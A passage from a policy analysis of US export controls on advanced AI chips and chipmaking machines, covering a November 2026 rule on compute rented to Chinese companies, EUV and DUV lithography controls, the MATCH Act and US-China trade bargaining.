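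Under the rule, anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

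12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the limit falls to roughly 300 B200s, or 38 servers with eight chips each. At $31,000 per chip, the price of the Super Micro servers, these would cost about $9 million.

A developer can still do a fair amount with 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips. V3 was a strong model for its time, but leading developers now use far more computing power, so the limit allows small or dated projects but not anything near the frontier.

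Several provisions make the limit harder to get round:

- **Linked data centres.** Sites that share workloads over a network count as one, so an operator can't divide a cluster between two buildings.
- **Indirect access.** The limit also covers computing power that a non-Chinese customer uses to train models for a Chinese company, or to provide models to one.
- **Ownership checks.** Exporters must obtain information about how the data centre vets its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.
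- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence for chips that it already has.

WilmerHale says BIS will presume that an exporter knew of a violation if a data centre won't supply information about its customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the refusal only as a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before it ships. The difference matters to a supplier deciding whether an assurance by phone is enough.

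Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, and the rule doesn't explain what happens to an operator whose application is still pending after the deadline.

Under BIS's one exemption, a data centre may rent any amount of computing power to a Chinese company for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but it doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. The same chips can do both jobs, so BIS will struggle to judge what a machine is being used for, as Western inspectors did with Soviet computers in the 1970s.

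### Licences by country

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is, because BIS considers diversion unusually likely there. This brings the number of countries where chip sales need a licence to about 45, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. BIS will review applications case by case, considering how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

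Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence for their own data centres in the five countries. Instead, their suppliers have to send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, the quantities and the total processing performance. But the limit on Chinese customers also applies to American companies. An American cloud company in Johor can import 10,000 chips without a licence, but it needs one before using them for a Chinese tenant on any significant scale.

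The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms under a separate rule from July 2026. Most chip sales there need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and buyers on a pre-approved list need none. Legal 500 notes that these privileges do not override the data-centre limit.

### How it differs from the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips each country could have. The November rule repealed it, along with its control on model weights. The Diffusion Rule gave companies from the United States and 18 allied countries privileged access, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Most other countries each had a fixed allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Large data-centre companies could apply for approval to build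 beyond that allocation. Those from the United States and the 18 allies could seek "universal" approval, which limited where they could put their chips, while those from elsewhere, other than China and similar countries, could seek "national" approval.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chip sales need a licence | Worldwide, with exceptions | About 45 countries |
| Main limit | Total computing power in a country | Computing power rented to Chinese companies |
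| Small orders | No licence up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | No such exception |
| Favoured buyers | Companies from the US and 18 allies | US companies in the five added countries, approved buyers in the Emirates |
| In force | Never enforced | From 19 November 2026 |

WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" because it is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule let a company export as a low-volume order. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the older one covered chips shipped to a single buyer in a calendar year (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A buyer could order about 1,700 H100s every year, regardless of who later rented them. The new threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies are using at any one time, so a data centre with no Chinese customers will never reach it.

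A national allocation is easier to enforce, since BIS only has to add up shipments. It also penalises a Malaysian hospital or a Brazilian bank for what a Chinese developer might do. The November rule does not affect most honest customers, but enforcing it means repeatedly checking who is using each data centre for as long as the chips last.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. BIS seems to have thought it needed a change in the law, as WilmerHale infers. The bill has some support in both parties, but Congress has not enacted it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

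Without the Act, BIS relies on its existing power over "in-country transfers". It argues that a data centre makes such a transfer, and so needs permission, when it switches its chips from permitted to prohibited customers. This is plausible because the 2018 export control law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. But an operator could reply that it is still the end user, that it still uses the chips to sell computing capacity, and that BIS used to say this service was outside the rules.

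BIS can clearly require exporters to get a licence before shipping chips to a particular kind of data centre, since that is an ordinary export restriction. Its authority is most doubtful over chips that arrived lawfully years ago and belong to a foreign company. If a court struck down controls on those chips, existing data centres could keep renting out computing power, and the Remote Access Security Act would be the obvious way to close the gap.

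The argument within the government may also weaken the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say publicly that someone else wrote their regulations. BIS will still decide the licence applications, and for data centres with Chinese customers it has published no criteria beyond "case by case". BIS was reluctant to write the rule, and it has plenty of room to apply that part leniently.

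### Ways around the limit

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so it doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. The company couldn't easily train one large model that way, because training needs fast connections between the chips. But it could run many small experiments, and it could run finished models for its customers, since that work is easy to split between sites.

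To get the 620,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier calculation while staying below the limit at every site, Chinese companies would need more than 800 separate data centres. Splitting is therefore a real option for one company with modest needs, but not for the whole industry.

A false customer is a bigger worry. A Chinese company can rent through a firm it sets up in a third country, with local directors and no visible Chinese owner. The rule covers this arrangement because it extends to indirect access and to control as well as ownership. But the data centre has to notice the deception, and acting on it would mean turning away a tenant who pays on time. The exporter sees only what the data centre tells it. A false tenant also doesn't need to fake any hardware, unlike the alleged front company in the Super Micro case.

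A tenant that hides its identity has to keep up the deception for as long as it rents computing power, whereas a smuggler has to deceive the seller only until the servers have left. The tenant has to log in, upload data and pay a monthly bill, and each of these leaves a record with the operator or a bank. The operator can also cut off the tenant as soon as it learns the truth, but nobody can recall a smuggled server.

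Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider applications to sell H200s outright to Chinese companies. It now applies the same case-by-case review to a foreign data centre that wants to rent them 760 of the same chip. Treating the two alike looks slightly odd. If the aim is to keep some control over how much computing power China has, renting is safer because Washington can stop a rental but can't undo a sale. A rental licence could also set conditions, such as access to usage records or a limit on the size of a training run.

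In February 2027, a foreign operator with many Chinese customers will have to decide whether to keep them. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and charges $1.50 per chip per hour, roughly what a Chinese university paid for H200s. At full use, it takes in about $130 million a year. If Chinese companies rent half of the chips, dropping those customers would cost it $65 million a year unless others took their place, which they probably would because demand for AI chips is high. The threat of losing future American chips is also serious for an operator that plans to expand, but it matters much less to one that has all the chips it wants and expects to run them for another four years.

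### The work for BIS

The rule gives BIS several new jobs. The bureau has to license shipments to five more countries, including some of Asia's busiest data-centre hubs. It has to decide on existing data centres within 90 days and read the monthly reports. It also has to investigate the tenants of data centres around the world, which is a lot of work for a bureau of its size.

Exporters will do most of the checking, as they do under the older rules. This should work reasonably well for large cloud companies, which already know who their big customers are. But for smaller operators, BIS depends on a chip seller, who depends on a server maker, who depends on a data centre's description of its customers, and all three companies earn money from the sale.

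The monthly reports could help more than the licences. They would give BIS a running count of the chips American companies have in each of the five countries, and show who holds them. But they cover only the exempt American buyers. For other companies, BIS will have the licence application, which shows what the buyer planned at the time and may be out of date within a year. BIS could ask licence holders for regular lists of their largest tenants and compare them with the payments banks see.

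### Malaysia and Singapore

To inspect a data centre in Johor or Singapore, BIS needs the host government's help, which Singapore's police gave at Megaspeed.

Singapore and Malaysia had both begun to act before the November rule. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. Singapore doesn't enforce American export rules as such, but it can prosecute people for deceiving suppliers under its own law. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips.

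In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures is a good way to check for missing chips. Ten thousand H100s running at full load draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, so if a data centre has imported that many and draws 2 megawatts, its operator needs to explain where the rest are. The disclosures won't show who is renting the chips, because a chip draws the same power for a Chinese tenant as for a Malaysian one. The government would also have to ask for customer lists.

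Malaysia has reasons both for and against doing that. Chinese tenants help fill its data centres, and China is its largest trading partner. The exemption for American companies also gives Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over Malaysian operators, which must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. But BIS has said that better controls and closer cooperation will count in a country's favour when it reviews licences. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tougher licensing and a lower status under US export rules.

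These threats are more credible than a threat to a large Chinese bank would be, because the United States can do without Malaysian data centres more easily than Malaysia can do without Nvidia's chips. But the business may move elsewhere, as part of the trade with Russia did. Chinese tenants who leave Malaysia could look for a data centre in a country that needs no licence to import chips, where only the 12 million TPP limit applies and the government has no particular reason to ask who they are.

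## Are chipmaking machines easier to control than chips?

A Chinese developer that can't smuggle or rent enough chips can still buy them from Huawei. But Huawei can sell only as many as its manufacturers can make, and those manufacturers depend on machines that come mostly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

The most important machines are lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only ASML makes EUV machines.

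A chipmaker with only DUV can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes machine time and can ruin chips. If each exposure spoiled 1% of the chips on a wafer, 82% would work after 20 exposures, but only 55% would work if DUV needed 60 exposures for the same design. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV to make 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and perhaps even 3-nanometre chips, but with worsening results and at an uneconomic cost. Without EUV, China can still make advanced chips, but fewer of them and at a higher cost.

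### Smuggling a machine the size of a bus

| | EUV machine | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | ASML | A few designers, selling through many resellers |
| Number in the world | About 340 | Tens of millions |
| Weight | About 180 tonnes | Light enough to carry by hand |
| Price | Over $100 million | Roughly $30,000 |
| Upkeep | Constant, by ASML's own staff | Can run for years without the maker |
| Resale | Hard to move without ASML | Dealers resell them openly in China |

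A document that ASML circulated in Washington lists 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, according to Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China*. ASML says that it can automatically detect when a machine loses its connection, and that customers can't relocate one without its help. The $2.5 billion that the front company in the Super Micro case allegedly spent would buy at most 25 EUV machines, about 7% of the total, and ASML would be unlikely to overlook that many going missing.

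A single failure would cost far more, however. Suppose an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and each wafer needs 20 exposures and yields 30 working AI processors. The machine could then support about 1.6 million processors a year, more than twice the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. (The factory would also need its other equipment, and people who could keep the EUV machine running without ASML.)

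### Has one reached China?

No EUV machine is known to have reached China. SMIC would have received its first in 2019, but the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to block the sale, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). ASML had still not shipped one to China by November 2026, Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

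In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised with ASML's leaders the possibility that an EUV machine had reached China. Other senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV components there, along with special equipment for transporting the machines. They declined to show the evidence and wouldn't say whether they had seen any of a complete machine. ASML denies the allegations. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but an accusation without published evidence isn't enough reason to reject the existing record.

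Parts and people are harder to track than whole machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the team took components from older, second-hand ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

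### The DUV machines that arrived in time

In March 2023, five months after the American controls, the Netherlands and Japan announced plans to match them, but Japan's rules took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports from customs data that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

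ASML sped up some shipments of DUV machines to China before the Dutch rules took effect. This was legal but frustrated the Biden administration. As with Nvidia's A800 chip, China still got much of what the controls were meant to keep from it.

The Dutch rules also left out two older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States began restricting them on its own in October 2023, on the grounds that they contained American parts. ASML then faced two licensing systems until the Dutch government took over licensing for both models in September 2024.

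### What allied governments can't do

Allied governments were slower to adopt rules, partly because they have fewer legal powers. Many of their controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, whose members must all agree before an item is added. Russia is a member and can block additions, which can take up to three years. Allen and Goldston compared countries' legal powers as of March 2025.

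| Power | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Control listed goods | Yes, including for China alone | Yes, but not for one country alone |
| Restrict named buyers | Entity List | Netherlands only through sanctions; Japan only for weapons and certain military buyers |
| Restrict by end use | Weapons and advanced chip production | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
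| Stop citizens from helping | Includes advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Reach goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No equivalent |

Companies can avoid export controls more easily when their government has no power over their foreign subsidiaries. In 2019, Japan began requiring licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies moved production to their Korean subsidiaries.

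But the Netherlands and Japan found ways to act without new treaties. The Dutch used an EU provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to cover 23 types of equipment. Allen and Goldston conclude that willingness to act and enforcement capacity matter as well as legal powers.

The biggest remaining difference between American and allied controls is over maintenance. American companies may not service advanced equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so, even where their governments would now refuse to let them sell the same machine. Like the suppliers of Soviet supercomputers, the allies could withhold maintenance, but they haven't.

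Washington has not used all its own powers either. BIS put SwaySure, a Huawei partner, on the Entity List in 2024, but its rules still let ASML do some business with the company. Senior officials complained to Bloomberg that ASML was helping SwaySure, though the administration could have banned this.

### How TSMC made chips for Huawei

China doesn't need a lithography machine if a foreign factory will make its chips. After TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, Huawei obtained processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) through another TSMC customer. AI Frontiers puts the number at over 2 million and calls the customer a shell company. News reports identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The arrangement became public in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor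 and found a TSMC die inside.

Huawei's 910C chip combines two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, over three times what Seagate paid.

No one had to smuggle anything out of TSMC's factory. The customer ordered the dies and TSMC delivered them, apparently without knowing who they were for. BIS first responded in January 2025 with a rule on the checks that chip factories must make, and tightened it in November 2026. The newer provisions, which Holland & Knight summarise, work roughly like this:

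1. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips, whatever the customer calls them. The November rule leaves factories fewer ways to show otherwise.
2. The factory checks who designed the chip. An "approved" designer has obtained that status from BIS. An "authorised" designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries.
3. If the designer is neither, the factory needs a licence to hand over the chips, wherever in the world they are going. The same applies to companies that package and test chips.

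A Chinese designer with Huawei as its hidden customer could no longer order these processors without a licence. The licence requirement also burdens honest companies. For example, an Israeli designer of advanced chips needs individual approval because Israel is outside the two groups.

Huawei could still try using a front company in an allied country. But designing an advanced processor takes engineers, software licences and tens of millions of dollars, so a new company with an expensive design and no known products should look suspicious. The factory also has the chip's layout, so unlike a freight company handling a sealed box, it can tell a large AI processor from a phone chip and compare the design with Huawei's published products.

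### The memory next to the processor

Huawei's processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. BIS's December 2024 restriction also covers memory made and sold in South Korea, under the foreign direct product rule. Allen and Goldston note that South Korea might gain an exemption if it adopts equivalent controls.

HBM is easier to control at the factory than finished AI chips are, because so few companies make it, but it is just as easy to smuggle afterwards. In mid-2025, most of the HBM in Huawei's AI chips was still foreign, either bought or smuggled, according to AI Frontiers. Restricting HBM matters even for the dies Huawei got from TSMC, since Huawei can't turn them into useful AI chips without memory.

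The leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, has faced weaker restrictions than SMIC, but it can't buy EUV machines or some other advanced equipment. Huawei still plans to use memory that is probably its own. Its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, is supposed to move 9.6 terabytes of data a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. That is well above the 6.5 terabytes a second at which BIS stops considering sales of American chips to China case by case. But the 9.6 figure is only a specification, and Huawei has not shown that it can get such memory in large quantities.

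### How many chips China makes

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Of these, Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, according to Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, and three smaller Chinese companies had between 3% and 5% each.

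These figures are for shipments, which can differ a lot from production. The Commerce Department told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, but according to IDC, Huawei shipped more than that in the first six months. The department may have underestimated Huawei's production, but Huawei was probably also still using dies from TSMC.

Counting units also hides the gap in quality. Huawei's specifications for its largest Ascend 950 system work out at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip, or half an H100. If all 572,000 had been chips of this kind, they would have added about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is as much computing power in six months as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in the whole of 2025. (Huawei also sold older models, so the calculation is rough.)

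Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SMIC makes them without EUV and gets substantially fewer working dies per wafer than TSMC. It reportedly wants to increase its production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it still couldn't produce enough to meet domestic demand.

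### Did the controls slow China down or spur it on?

AI Frontiers argues that the equipment controls set China back a long way. Without them, it says, SMIC would have used generous state funding to buy many EUV machines and would now be second only to TSMC in advanced chips. Nobody can verify that, and SMIC might have struggled with EUV, as some experienced chipmakers did. But SMIC had tried to buy a machine and the Chinese government was willing to pay, so the company would almost certainly be making more advanced chips than it is now.

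ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales pushes Chinese companies to develop competing machines faster. ASML would lose revenue from tighter rules, but some evidence supports his claim. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. The EUV prototype came from a six-year national programme that seems to have started around 2019, when the Dutch government was blocking SMIC's purchase. A chipmaker that could order from ASML would have had little reason to risk its production on an untried Chinese machine.

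Restricting Nvidia's chip sales sends customers to Huawei, but restricting chipmaking machines limits how many of them Huawei can supply. The price of Huawei's 950PR chip has reportedly risen by about 20%, and the company can't fill its orders, so supply seems to be limiting its sales more than demand is at present. The equipment controls could therefore have slowed Huawei's growth even though its shipments have increased.

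Some of the extra demand came from Chinese decisions rather than American policy. Beijing makes Chinese companies seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and DeepSeek tailored its V4 model to Huawei's chips and software. The resulting software improvements could outlast the shortage.

Until Chinese machines are good enough for mass production, the controls on machines probably reduce China's chip supply more than they increase it. This could change in the 2030s if the EUV programme meets even its later date.

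### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to bring allied rules up to the American standard. Its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the main provisions:

- It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. (An amendment dropped a similar ban on one kind of etching machine.)
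- It names five Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. Suppliers to any of their plants or affiliates would need licences for equipment, spare parts and servicing, with a presumption of denial.
- It would give the government 60 days to identify the equipment and plants covered, and Commerce 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allies.
- If the talks failed, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to the allies' equipment.

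The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

Supporters point out that a Chinese company can buy machines for an older factory and later move them to an advanced one, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Controls that cover whole companies would remove that option. American equipment makers also complain that they lose business to foreign competitors that face looser rules. The Biden and Trump administrations both raised maintenance with the Dutch and Japanese, but talks alone have achieved little.

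The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. A full ban on servicing machines there could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also objects that Washington wants tighter controls from its allies while it lets some advanced AI chips go to China. "That doesn't add up," he said, as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. He has a point, because a licensed H200 adds to China's computing power immediately, while a ban on DUV machines would reduce China's chip output only gradually. The bill's sponsors could answer that the administration made the H200 decision, not them.

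The ban on sales might achieve little for several years. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Ending maintenance would work faster, because stockpiled machines still need repairs. Without ASML's help, yields at Chinese factories would reportedly fall within 12–18 months, though the damage could be smaller if Chinese technicians learn to do some of the work.

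Washington has more leverage over ASML than it had over Europe's pipeline suppliers in 1982, because ASML's machines contain American parts. Under its December 2024 rule, BIS also claims authority over foreign equipment that contains any chip made with American technology, as almost all chips are. Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes he will ask Washington not to enforce it, and that he will consider countermeasures with the EU.

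The bill could also repeat the mistake of 2023, because allies would have up to 240 days, with the extension, to adopt their own rules, and Chinese companies could use that time to buy DUV machines and spare parts. Commerce could ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep shipments at their usual level during the talks, but both governments would have to accept that limit before agreeing to anything else.

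## What do retaliation and trade bargaining do to enforcement?

China has repeatedly taken countermeasures since 2024, while the Dutch government has only talked about them. In return for lifting some of its countermeasures, China has got Washington to suspend or loosen some US controls.

### Minerals as a chokepoint

In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in chips, satellites and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

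China took a more damaging step in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. It began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and magnets made with them, to any country. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the small, powerful magnets in car motors and missiles. Exporters had to say who would use the goods and then wait for approval. Magnets ran short within weeks, and in May Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week.

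Licensing suits bargaining better than a ban because officials can slow or speed up approvals without announcing anything. Licensing can also do damage even when it covers little trade. The United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, by the Geological Survey's estimate, or about 0.005% of its goods imports. These figures exclude finished magnets.

China has trouble enforcing its own controls too. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States from Thailand and Mexico.

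### The affiliates rule

In July 2025 the US government agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip it had restricted in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had linked the sales to a deal on magnets.

In September 2025 BIS tried to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted affiliates. Its affiliates rule extended the licence requirement to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50% or more. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of a new firm and another owned 25%, suppliers would need a licence to sell to that firm.

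On 9 October China announced much wider mineral controls. It added five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The United States claims similar authority over some goods made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended its October rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). China kept its April licensing system.

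Suspending the rule barely loosened the controls on AI chips, because a Chinese-owned company needs a licence for the most advanced ones anyway. The rule matters more for goods that need a licence only because of who is buying them, such as many ordinary computers and factory parts. Without it, BIS has to name each affiliate separately, and it added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year after October 2025. A subsidiary that a listed company set up in that period could have bought such goods lawfully. Exporters still have to investigate when they see signs of a listed owner, but many owners are easy to hide.

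### Another two months

Most of the suspensions were due to end around 10 November 2026, and China's suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on 27 November. Trump and Xi met in Washington that September and extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027. Both governments then renewed their suspensions.

| Suspended measure | Announced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
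| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | April 2025 | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on trade and investment by 11 US organisations | April 2025 | About 10 January 2027 |
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's additional rare-earth controls | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |

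The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) leaves the affiliates rule unchanged, so the rule will take effect again in January unless the bureau acts again. China has also kept some discretion over the organisations on its two lists. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) says exporters must still apply to the commerce ministry before selling dual-use goods to the 16 entities.

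Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, by the Chinese account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI and drug control. That account mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths, and the White House didn't immediately publish its own, so any agreement on chips was not made public. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* notes that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, so the truce had brought only partial relief.

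BIS took two actions around the time of the meeting that risked Chinese retaliation. On 16 November it released its rule on rented computing power. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. BIS then listed Megaspeed on 23 November. China still renewed its suspension of the mineral ban the next day.

American officials who hold back enforcement for fear of retaliation may therefore be more cautious than they need to be. But China renewed the suspension for only two months, so it may be waiting. It also has a reason to spare Trump, whom it sees as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, according to Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

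### Selling the H200

After the H20 reversal, Trump said in August 2025 that the government would receive 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China. When he approved H200 sales in December, after meeting Xi in Busan, he set the government's share at 25%. The chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Asia to China, and the importer pays a 25% tariff on entry. The government probably collects the money this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

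Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions that BIS set in January:

- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.
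- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, which include screening.

The tariff gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October 2026. A 25% tariff on those sales would be $600 million, about three times BIS's 2024 budget, though the real amount may be lower because the tariff applies to the import value. In Bapat and Kwon's model, a government hesitates because enforcement costs its companies money, but here enforcement would cost the government money as well.

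China's government has also restricted purchases. In 2025, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

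An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them nearly match the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. But the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $28,000 per chip, the stockpile would be worth about $17 billion, seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sold, or the two sources overstated the number.

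The shortage has also made smuggling more profitable. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips. If a comparable Blackwell server costs $500,000 elsewhere, the premium is about 500%. By the earlier calculation, the authorities would have to intercept more than 60% of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable if the fine were twice the value of the goods.

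On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). She gave no reason, but Jensen Huang had resigned the week before over the scandal that linked him to Alice Huang, and the company may have wanted to reassure regulators. Those sales were only about 2% of its revenue. After Washington had spent a year arguing about whether to allow the trade, a Chinese ministry and Nvidia largely stopped it.

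### Do licensed sales keep China dependent?

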